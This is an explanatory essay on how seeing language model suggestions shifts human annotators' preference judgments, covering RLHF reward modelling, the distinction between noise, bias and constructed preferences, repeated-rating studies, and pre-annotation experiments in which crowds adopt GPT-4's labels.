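# How exposure to language model outputs shifts the preferences of annotators and users

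## What does it mean for a model's output to change a preference?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn part of their behaviour from human judgments. Developers pay annotators to label texts and to say which of two model outputs is better, then train later versions of the model on the answers. Users also make judgments when they rate a reply or choose one chatbot's manner over another's. Both groups have often already seen a model's output, suggestion or past behaviour when they judge. This exposure can shift their judgments, and experimenters have measured by how much, but it is harder to say exactly what has changed.

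Suppose an annotator has to compare two replies to someone who has just lost a job. Reply A is sympathetic, and reply B lists practical steps. Working alone, the annotator would mark A as better, but the screen shows a model's suggestion that B is better, and the annotator marks B. The suggestion changed the label, but it may or may not have changed the annotator's preference, meaning the disposition to choose one reply over the other. The annotator may never have had a preference.

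One person cannot judge the same pair for the first time both with and without the suggestion. Researchers therefore measure the shift as the difference between the judgments of people who saw the suggestion and those of people who did not, or who saw the opposite one.

### How a choice becomes a training signal

The standard method for turning such marks into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good responses that people wrote. They then collect comparisons between responses, since people find comparing two responses much easier than writing an ideal one, and use them to fit a reward model. The reward model is usually a second language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Finally, they adjust the original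 model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point.

Some comparisons are easy. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer.

To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the chance that a person prefers A to B at

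P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents this formula as a random utility model, in which each response has a hidden reward, the person's impression of it includes a random disturbance, and the person picks the response that seems better at the time. If the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a skewed bell curve, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. In this model, the difference in quality exists before anyone is asked about it, and the person's choice is a noisy measurement of that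 difference.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this as a formal assumption, that some reward function generates all the choice probabilities, and lists ways people violate it. Their choices can run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Annotators also differ from one another, and one cannot tell from pairwise choices alone which types of annotator are in the pool. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, points to another assumption, usually unstated, that the way a question is asked makes no difference, so scores from one framing or context are interchangeable with scores from another. Showing a suggestion on the screen is one way of changing how the question is asked.

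### Noise and bias

It helps to write the annotator's answer as a sum:

answer = underlying preference + push from exposure + random error

Positive numbers favour A, on the same scale as the Bradley–Terry scores, so the annotator picks A whenever the sum is above zero. Suppose the underlying preference is +0.5, which mildly favours A, the sympathetic reply.

If the switch was noise, the push is zero. A person with a leaning of 0.5 picks A about 62% of the time, and this was one of the times they didn't. Two independent answers from such a person would disagree 47% of the time even if they saw no model output. Collecting more answers solves this problem, because the share of A's settles at 62%, from which the formula recovers the leaning of 0.5.

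If the switch was bias, the leaning is still +0.5, but the suggestion adds a push of, say, −1. The sum is −0.5, so the annotator picks A only 38% of the time. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of −0.5, but that has the wrong sign. If the developers remove the suggestion, the annotator's choices reflect the original leaning again.

The best-known mechanism for such a push is anchoring, the pull of a judgment toward a value that came first. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for those who started from 10 and 45 for those who started from 65. Payment for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky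 and Kahneman proposed that people adjust away from the starting value and stop too soon. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) notes that evidence for biases from insufficient adjustment had only recently appeared, and its own findings are about starting values that people generate for themselves. A suggested label comes from outside, so the mechanism may not be the same.

The wheel experiment differs from annotation in a more basic way. The United Nations had an actual percentage of African members, so an estimate could be wrong and the wheel could make it more wrong. An annotator can't look up whether sympathy is better than practical advice. A suggestion can bias the annotator's answer only if the annotator already had a leaning for it to distort.

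### Learning and discovery

The suggestion might also have been useful. For example, it might send the annotator back to reply A, where they notice a promise of benefits that the person cannot claim. We can model this by splitting the underlying preference into two parts: how much the annotator cares about each quality of a reply (warmth, accuracy, practicality), and how much of that quality they believe each reply has. New information changes what the annotator believes about the replies, but not how much they care about each quality. The preference between these two replies moves from +0.5 to −0.5, and the annotator now picks A 38% of the time, the same as under bias. But this annotator is serving the same goal better than before, and removing the suggestion would not bring the old answer back, because they still know about the mistake.

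People can be ignorant of their own tastes as well as of the facts. The economist Charles Plott developed this idea as the discovered preference hypothesis, the subtitle of *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Preference Discovery*, a later paper by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, takes up Plott's suggestion that people may not know what they like until they have consumed it, and may choose badly in the meantime. In the sum, this adds a term for error about oneself:

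answer = underlying preference + error about oneself + push from exposure + random error

The new term shrinks with experience but, unlike random error, does not average out when the question is repeated. Perhaps our annotator would always have valued practical help more (an underlying preference of −0.5) but had never received any, and assumed that a newly unemployed person mostly wants comfort. After reading a few practical replies, the annotator would give answers closer to that underlying preference. If so, people who start from different exposures should give much the same answers once they have enough experience.

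Some evidence supports this. *Preference Discovery* cites experiments in which people who choose repeatedly, with feedback, converge on the true value of a good. It also cites experiments in which familiar anomalies fade, such as the gap between what people would pay for a thing and what they would accept to part with it. In the convergence experiments, however, the true value was "induced", meaning that the experimenters had set it. People can evidently find a value that exists, but this result doesn't show whether one exists when nobody has set it.

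### Answers with no preference behind them

A person may have no preference for a model's output to change. Survey researchers encountered this possibility long before language models existed. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on interviews that had put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. A person's first answer predicted the third about as well as the second did, whereas the second would have been the better predictor if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse proposed that a small core held fixed opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) summarises his argument: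 people without a meaningful attitude politely choose an option to indulge the interviewer. Such answers became known as non-attitudes.

Other scholars, including Christopher Achen, attributed the same instability to vague questions that measure citizens' stable true attitudes badly. Zaller and Feldman rejected both accounts. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues, and that a question brings a sample of these to mind. Recently activated considerations are more likely to appear in the sample, and the answer is its average. One teacher in their data gave opposite answers a month apart, with no sign of guessing either time. In May, the teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

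This model accounts for exposure more naturally than the other two, since whatever a person has just seen is more likely to be in the sample. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman recall, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The model also implies that people who stop to think should give more reliable answers, but in Zaller and Feldman's data they did not, and the less politically aware even became less consistent. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, judged that the core of a 1992 book built around the same sampling idea still worked, but that the book gave too little weight to opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape. Some annotators will have opinions about some replies that are similarly hard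 to shift.

Psychologists who study choice reached a similar view. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviewed two decades of experiments with pairs of gambles. In one experiment, at a Las Vegas casino, the first bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then put a higher selling price on the riskier one.

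People attended mostly to the probabilities when choosing, but when pricing they seem to have started from the amount they could win and adjusted downward too little. This is anchoring again, but here it is part of how people form a value in the first place. In a later experiment that Slovic describes, 90% of such reversals came from the change in the method of asking, and only 10% from intransitive choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is evidence against the assumption Wu finds in RLHF. Slovic concluded that people build their preferences for complex or unfamiliar options on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list."

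Economists tried hard to discredit the result. Plott himself, with David Grether, ran experiments in 1979 that controlled for thirteen possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. They did eventually disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A defender of discovered preferences can say that the players finally learned what they wanted. Someone on Slovic's side could answer that this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who lose money by being inconsistent will become consistent whether or not they had a preference to discover.

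For a pure non-attitude, the sum loses its first term:

answer = push from exposure + random error

With construction it needs rewriting altogether:

answer = average of the considerations now in mind + random error

If annotators build their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations are in front of them, then exposure to a model's suggestion and the wording of the question both affect which considerations they use. The suggestion has no existing preference to distort, so the word "bias" no longer fits well. Annotators who saw no suggestion also built their answers, from whatever else was in front of them. The gap between the groups still measures the effect of the suggestion, but there is no special reason to treat the unexposed group's answers as the true ones.

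### Why the difference matters

A reward model cannot distinguish these cases. If 70% of annotators pick B when the screen shows a suggestion for B, the Bradley–Terry formula scores B 0.85 points higher than the alternative, whether the annotators were biased, learned something, discovered a taste or formed a preference on the spot.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that in RLHF, one should establish whether a label records a preference before deciding how to combine labels. They consider it defensible to train on weak preferences, such as that of an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. But they object that random utility models treat answers from people with no preference, and variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation, in the same way as weak preferences. They also grant that many RLHF comparisons involve clear differences in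 quality, where stable preferences are likely. The question about the South African president is surely one of those. The two replies about the lost job look more like the contested, value-laden cases that worry them.

The right response to the annotator's switch depends on which account is correct, and telling them apart takes tests such as asking again later or in different words. If the developers had decided that replies to distressed people should above all be practical, an annotator who marks the wrong reply has made an error about a known goal. Hiding the suggestion, allowing more time or adding a second annotator could correct it. If nobody has decided whether the reply should comfort or instruct, the intent is unformed and does not yet determine which output is better. More careful evaluation may then make the labels more consistent, but it cannot by itself supply the missing goal.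 Reading outputs may prompt people to form one, just as graders sometimes revise their standards while grading (criteria drift), but they still have to choose what the reply is for. Slovic quotes advice from an earlier paper on valuing the environment that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

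## How can a real shift be told apart from noise?

Random error alone makes people switch answers, so anyone measuring the effect of exposure needs to know how often this happens. Take an annotator who mildly prefers the sympathetic reply A to the practical reply B, and picks A three times in four. If the annotator judges the pair twice without remembering the first answer, the chance that the two answers differ is

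0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375

So 37.5% of such annotators would switch with no change of mind. If they had seen a model's suggestion between the two judgments, all of these switches could be wrongly attributed to it. On average, half of the switches go from A to B and half from B to A, so the share choosing A stays at 75%. A real shift toward B would lower that share.

Researchers seldom measure test-retest reliability, the stability of one person's answers over time. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language processing, reported it. Dataset builders usually report how well different annotators agree, which mixes each person's inconsistency with real differences between people.

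When annotators judge the same items twice, their consistency depends heavily on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies antithesis in research papers, included 80 hidden repeats, on which one annotator kept 61 labels and the other kept 67. The first annotator's changes look like noise, since three items gained the label "annoying" and four lost it. The second annotator gave that label to 5.6% of one group's items in the first batch and 10.0% of that group's items in a batch labelled on another day. Because the items came in random order, this increase looks more like a changed standard. The repeats alone contained too few changes to reveal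 it.

Moral choices can be less stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, over three to five sessions, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who departs from it 20% of the time would answer differently on 32% of retests.

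In the study by Keswani and colleagues, answers were least stable when the choice was hard. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern from noise alone, because random error more easily overturns a small difference in value, so the pattern is not good evidence for their view that the instability is more than random noise. Their better evidence of real change comes from fitting a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between a person's fitted models was lower the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Under pure noise, the gap between sessions should make no difference.

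### What averaging removes

If each answer has an independent random error of typical size s, the average of n answers has an error of about s/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many answers. If annotators pick A 75% of the time, the observed share of A answers will typically be off by 8.7 percentage points with 25 answers, 4.3 with 100 and 2.2 with 400.

A bias b that all the annotators share does not shrink. The typical total error is

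√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose ratings on a 100-point scale have a random error of 20 points, and a suggestion raises everyone's rating by 5. The average rating is then typically off by 7.1 points with 16 annotators, 5.4 with 100 and 5.0 with 10,000. Averaging over more annotators can cancel biases that differ from person to person, but it can't remove the 5-point shift, because the suggestion pushes everyone's rating the same way.

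Comparing exposed and unexposed annotators can reveal whether exposure shifts their preferences in the same direction, but the comparison also has random error. Suppose 75% of unexposed annotators pick option A and 65% of exposed annotators do. With 100 people in each group, the ten-point gap is only 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. With 400 in each group, the same gap is 3.1 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance.

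### Looking for preferences in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of missing preferences in two existing datasets. They sort annotators' responses into four types, each with its own treatment. Developers should exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. Constructed preferences carry some information about what the annotator was weighing, but developers need better ways of asking about them. Measurement artefacts come from failures of the task, such as a misread reply, so developers should fix the task or screen the annotators. Genuine preferences can be used in training even if they are not fully settled.

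Researchers can tell these types apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, or comparing a person's answers to different questions about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues treat instability over time as a sign of a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording as a sign of a constructed preference. They grant that consistency checks miss differences in how annotators interpret a term, since an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both look reliable.

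The first dataset, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked with language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100 on a slider that showed no numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored near-identical material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%), and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, reply and model were identical. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

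Of the 44 cases, 25 were classed as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This case was classed as a constructed preference because a reader could see the reply as balanced or as evasive. Another person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's prompt, and this case was classed as an artefact.

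These classifications depend more on the researchers' reading of the content than on the scores. All 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, but the researchers had reasoned from the start that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. They also note that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

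Most repeated ratings of identical replies in PRISM also can't show whether a preference is stable over time, because participants gave both scores at the same moment. After the opening turn, participants saw two replies from the same model together and rated both. Kirk and colleagues report that most cases in which one person rated an identical prompt and reply more than once were duplicate replies to a single prompt. Some participants may have given identical replies different scores because the task seemed to call for a difference.

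The second dataset gives a better test of wording. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to a model on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

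Average ratings help separate noise from bias. For a pair of requests about how to reverse-engineer an app, 22% of people gave the two requests widely different ratings, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual differences cancelled out, as random error should. For the reactor pair, 24% gave widely different ratings, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, a 15-point difference that adding more annotators would not remove. Either the wording pushed people's ratings in the same direction, or people did not regard the two requests as equivalent.

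Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens to the final labels without the inconsistent annotators. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so they grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / average variance within random groups of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied about as much within the theme as across prompts in general. Most annotators' ratios averaged below 1. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did.

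According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The detailed results support smaller numbers. Mean ratings differ by 13.2 points between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6. To compare verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority view. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% appears to add the two together. Some verdicts would flip even with a randomly chosen half, since Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts.

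A high ratio is also not clearly a fault. The prompts range from benign to harmful by design, so ratings within a theme should vary. Someone who rates every mention of self-harm as very harmful gets a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a worried question from a request for instructions gets a higher one and probably gives lower ratings on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the link between inconsistency and leniency as evidence that inconsistency has a direction. The same link could appear because some people make finer distinctions than others, even if everyone had a preference.

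### A missing preference or a poor instrument

Unstable answers may come from a poor question rather than a missing preference, as Achen argued about surveys. One way to investigate is to change how the question is asked while keeping the people and the material the same. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators on a graduate course judge pairs of model replies both by rating each reply from 1 to 5 and by a direct comparison, in which they chose the better reply or stated no preference. The preference implied by a person's ratings matched their direct comparison only 60% of the time, hardly better than the 59% agreement between two different people who both compared directly. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the two formats, and about 12% of cases were outright reversals.

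If some pairs of replies gave people nothing to prefer, annotators should disagree on those pairs in both formats. But the sets of pairs on which they strongly disagreed in each format overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the way preferences were measured causes much of the inconsistency, especially as the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The low overlap also fits the idea that people construct their preferences as they answer, because each format may bring different considerations to mind, as pricing and choosing did with Slovic's gambles.

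People can also waver over particular replies while being steady about what they want in general. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Within a single sitting, a participant's ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet when participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. People easily agree with their own words, and nearly half edited the text when given the option, though mostly in small ways. Still, someone can have a lasting preference for factual answers without being sure which of two factual answers is better.

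A changed answer is sometimes an improvement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled social influence techniques in texts and later relabelled some of them. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is low, but perfect agreement would have meant they had learned nothing, so a filter that keeps only annotators who repeat their earlier labels would exclude those who learned.

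Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. This makes carelessness less likely as a full explanation, but a poor instrument could still contribute, because attentive people can struggle with a vague question or an awkward scale.

### How a stable preference can seem to move

An obvious way to study exposure is to record people's judgments, show them a model's output and ask again. Random error can make this design find shifts that never happened. People who gave an unusually high first rating probably had an upward error that time, and it is unlikely to recur in full. If ratings are equally spread on both occasions and r is the test-retest correlation, then

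expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

If ratings average 50 both times and the two sets have a correlation of 0.6, people who first gave 90 will give about 74 the next time. If they had read a critical model output in between, it would seem to have lowered their ratings by 16 points. This effect, regression to the mean, does not change a whole group's average. It misleads researchers when they select or sort people by their first answers. For instance, they might find that the people who disagreed most with a model moved furthest toward it, which regression tends to produce even if the model had no influence.

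*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports a shift that is probably due in part to noise. Two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, including some on which they had disagreed sharply. Scores changed most on the texts with the widest disagreement, and the annotators ended up agreeing with each other more closely than with their own earlier scores. They may have learned something, but texts chosen for disagreement also tend to be those on which the two annotators' errors happened to point in opposite directions, so some convergence would have occurred anyway.

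Psychologists overlooked a related artefact for decades. In experiments that began with Jack Brehm in 1956, people rated several items, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated them again. The chosen item's rating typically rose and the rejected one's fell. Psychologists took this to mean that choosing had changed the preference. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern appears even when preferences are stable, because the choice reveals a difference that the first ratings did not capture.

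Suppose an annotator's true liking is 60 for reply A and 40 for reply B, and each rating comes out either 10 too high or 10 too low. The first ratings can tie only at 50, when A is rated too low and B too high. An experimenter who looks for ties will select this case. The annotator then chooses A, which they like more, and rates both replies again. The second ratings average 60 and 40, so A seems to have gained 10 points and B to have lost 10, although the annotator's true liking for each reply is the same as before.

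Chen and Risen had some people choose only after they had completed both sets of ratings. Ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved apart between the first set and the second, so the choice could not have caused the change. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman covered only experiments that avoid this artefact and still found that choosing changes preferences. The effect therefore exists, but the older experiments could not establish it. The same artefact could affect any study that groups users by the chatbot they chose and then looks for changes in their ratings.

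Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. In 1962, the psychiatrist Martin Orne called the cues that let them guess "demand characteristics". Someone who reads a one-sided model output and then answers a question on the same topic can easily guess the purpose of the study, so their answer may change even if their preference doesn't.

### Designs that isolate the effect of exposure

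Random assignment controls for regression to the mean because the exposed and unexposed groups start with a similar mix of high and low errors and so regress by similar amounts. It also controls for Chen and Risen's artefact, provided that researchers compare the groups as originally assigned and don't re-sort people by what they chose.

Experimenters can get a stronger contrast by pushing two groups in opposite directions. If a suggestion for A raises the share choosing A by five points and a suggestion for B lowers it by five, the groups end up ten points apart. Detecting a gap twice as large takes about a quarter as many people. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as practice or fatigue, cancels out when they are compared. Without a third, unexposed group, experimenters can't tell whether both suggestions worked or only one. Guessing can also still affect the result, because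 participants in each group can follow the hint they were given.

A delayed follow-up helps tell a real shift from noise, especially if it comes as a separate survey that does not mention the model. By then, any hint about what the study is testing is weaker, and the output is less fresh in people's minds. But many participants do not come back. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the kidney study, only 404 completed three sessions. If different kinds of people drop out of each arm, the arms are no longer comparable.

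Asking annotators the same question again shows how much noise to expect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. This would catch extreme cases but gives only a rough estimate for any one person. With 20 repeats, an annotator who truly switches answers 37.5% of the time could easily appear to switch 27% or 48% of the time. It also helps to repeat items both within and between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did. Switches within a session are mostly noise, so a higher rate between sessions suggests some real change.

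### Six tests

These designs can establish that exposure shifted people's judgments, but not whether those people had a preference beforehand. The two possibilities predict different results, at least roughly, on six further tests.

| Test | If people had no settled preference | If they had one and the evaluation was noisy or biased |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence after the output is gone | The shift can last, because exposure helped to form the view | The shift fades and earlier answers return |
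| Lasting separation of opposed arms | The arms stay apart, even as people gain experience | The arms come back together as errors wear off |
| Warnings or payment for accuracy | Little effect, because there is no earlier preference to recover | The shift shrinks, if people can notice and correct the error |
| Strength of the original view | The shift is concentrated among people with weak views or none | People with firm views also feel the push, though it changes fewer of their answers |
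| Endorsement after disclosure of the influence | Many people keep the new answer as their own | Most people go back to their earlier answer |
| Spread to related questions | The new view carries over to questions that the output did not cover | The shift stays with the question that carried the suggestion |

None of these tests is enough on its own to tell a real shift from noise. A shift may persist because a good argument changed a settled preference, or because a false claim misled someone and nobody corrected it. A preference that someone constructed on the spot may disappear by the next question. Opposed arms may continue to differ because neither group has had the experience that would reveal its error. If they converge, social pressure may be the cause.

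Incentives are an unreliable test because some biases persist despite them, as anchoring on the number from a wheel of fortune did. A warning can also hint at which answer the experimenter wants.

The test of weak views can mislead, because even a uniform bias changes more answers among people with weak views. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a push of −1 lowers the chance of choosing A by 24 points for a person with a leaning of 0.5, but by only 7 points, from 95% to 88%, for a person with a leaning of 3. Researchers therefore need to compare shifts on the underlying scale, not just in percentages.

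People who endorse an answer after disclosure may be defending it to seem consistent. Some will even give reasons for a choice they didn't make when an experimenter secretly swaps it for their own, an effect known as choice blindness. Carryover to related questions could also come from a false belief about the facts or a general habit of rating more leniently.

Several results together are stronger evidence of a real shift than any one alone. An experiment might find that two groups shown opposing model outputs still differ months later, and that most people in each group stand by their answers even after learning how the model influenced them and receiving the same facts. If these people had a settled preference all along, there must be errors in their answers that persisted despite time, information and reflection.

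## Do annotators move toward the labels a model suggests?

Annotators often correct labels that a machine has already filled in, a practice known as pre-annotation. By 1993, linguists were having people correct automatic analyses of sentences. Researchers now also use language models to suggest answers to questions of interpretation, such as whether a speaker sounds mistrustful of vaccines. In most experiments on such questions, annotators who see a model's suggestions choose labels much closer to the model's than annotators who don't.

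### Suggested themes for community conversations

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers. Their main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 labels for them, such as "Employers" for excerpts in which someone's workplace influenced a health decision. Five annotators read each excerpt and ticked every label that applied. A label became the crowd's decision if at least three ticked it.

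The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a plain list of labels chosen by GPT-4 after each excerpt, headed "Suggested tags:". A third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI:", and a fourth saw GPT-4's choices highlighted among the answer options. A fifth saw a plain list of suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The researchers also ran a control group and a plain-list group on conversations from Boston, which had a codebook of 41 labels. Each of the seven groups had about 1,000 annotations. In the conference abstract, Schroeder and colleagues give 350 annotators instead of 410, and 350 is the number this design needs if everyone labels 20 excerpts.

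Seeing the labels that GPT-4 had picked for an excerpt raised the share of them that the crowd chose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. When four of the five annotators had to agree on a label, the share rose from 24% to between 56% and 65%. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided and 38% when the interface highlighted them. Crowds that saw Llama's suggestions chose 65% of them.

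Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Results for all three GPT-4 formats fall within the same six-point range, and annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful in each. This doesn't test whether annotators would endorse their answers after disclosure, because they were told only the source of the suggestions, and were told before answering.

The suggestions saved no time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's and 91 seconds with Llama's. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions for each excerpt, which may explain the difference. But even if the rating took ten seconds, no assisted group would have been faster than its control group.

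Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community. On built-in check questions with near-obvious answers, about 12% of responses were wrong, and suggestions did not significantly change that rate. These questions could detect annotators who had stopped reading, but not those who read the excerpt and then settled for the suggested interpretation.

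### What a majority vote does to a shared push

The jump from 40% to more than 80% partly reflects the voting rule. Suppose an unaided annotator has a 0.4 chance of applying a certain label, and a suggestion raises this to 0.6. If five annotators decide independently, each with chance p, the chance that at least three apply the label is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This comes to about 0.32 when p is 0.4 and 0.68 when p is 0.6, so a 20-point shift in each annotator's probability becomes a 37-point shift in the majority's. With 25 annotators, the majority's probability would go from about 0.15 to 0.85. Adding annotators, the usual remedy for noisy labels, therefore makes the effect of the suggestion larger here.

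The amplification depends on how likely annotators were to apply the label without the suggestion. If a suggestion raises each person's chance of applying it from 0.05 to 0.25, also a 20-point shift, the chance of a majority rises only from about 0.001 to 0.10. Majority voting amplifies a suggestion's effect on labels that divide people, which are common in interpretive tasks, and reduces it on labels that hardly anyone would have applied.

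The figures from Schroeder and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how far individual annotators moved. The average number of annotators who applied a label equals the sum of the shares of labels applied by at least one, two, three, four and five annotators. For the unaided group, the shares for at least three, four and five are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.08. The other two are unpublished, but each must lie between 0.40 and 1. Dividing the sum by five shows that the average unaided annotator applied between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's labels. The same calculation gives between 65% and 78% for the assisted groups. Individuals therefore moved by at least 11 percentage points and possibly by much more, while the crowd's decisions moved by more than 40 points.

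### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Developers often measure a model against human labels. A common measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 across the 20 New York labels and Llama averaged 0.44 when measured against the unaided crowd's labels. Each model scored 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions.

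Neither model had improved. As Schroeder and colleagues say, nobody would recommend evaluating a model this way, but a team can easily end up doing so by having people review a model's output and then treating the approved labels as human judgment.

The label "Employers" shows how this can happen. In one excerpt, a resident praises a local organisation and says, "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." GPT-4 suggested "Employers". Under the codebook, the label is for employment as a factor in a health decision. The speaker doesn't mention such a decision, though the suggestion is plausible because she or he is talking about jobs. GPT-4 applied the label to 24 excerpts and the unaided crowd to 8. GPT-4's score on the label was 0.50 against the unaided crowd and 0.91 against the crowd that had seen its suggestions.

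Such changes can alter what a reader concludes from the labels. The unaided crowd found speakers citing data as a reason for their vaccine decisions in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, making it the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook. The crowd with GPT-4's plain list found it in 19, the same number as wanting life to return to normal. A health department that relied on the second set of labels might put more effort into publishing statistics.

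### Experts and warnings

An earlier study suggests that experts also move toward a model's labels, not only crowdworkers, who might be unusually easy to sway because they know little about the subject and have no stake in the labels. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four specialists in international policy to analyse interviews of about an hour on AI policy in India. In the main comparison, each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of one interview unaided and of another with GPT-4's suggestions, so that every interview was labelled once each way. Agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.44 for the unaided versions and 0.72 for the assisted ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

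Agreement was higher with suggestions in all four interviews, by 9 to 48 points. Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but their test treats each paragraph as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty when there are only four experts and four interviews. If suggestions had no effect, agreement would still be higher with them in all four interviews one time in sixteen. The result is persuasive mainly because the larger crowdworker experiment found a difference in the same direction.

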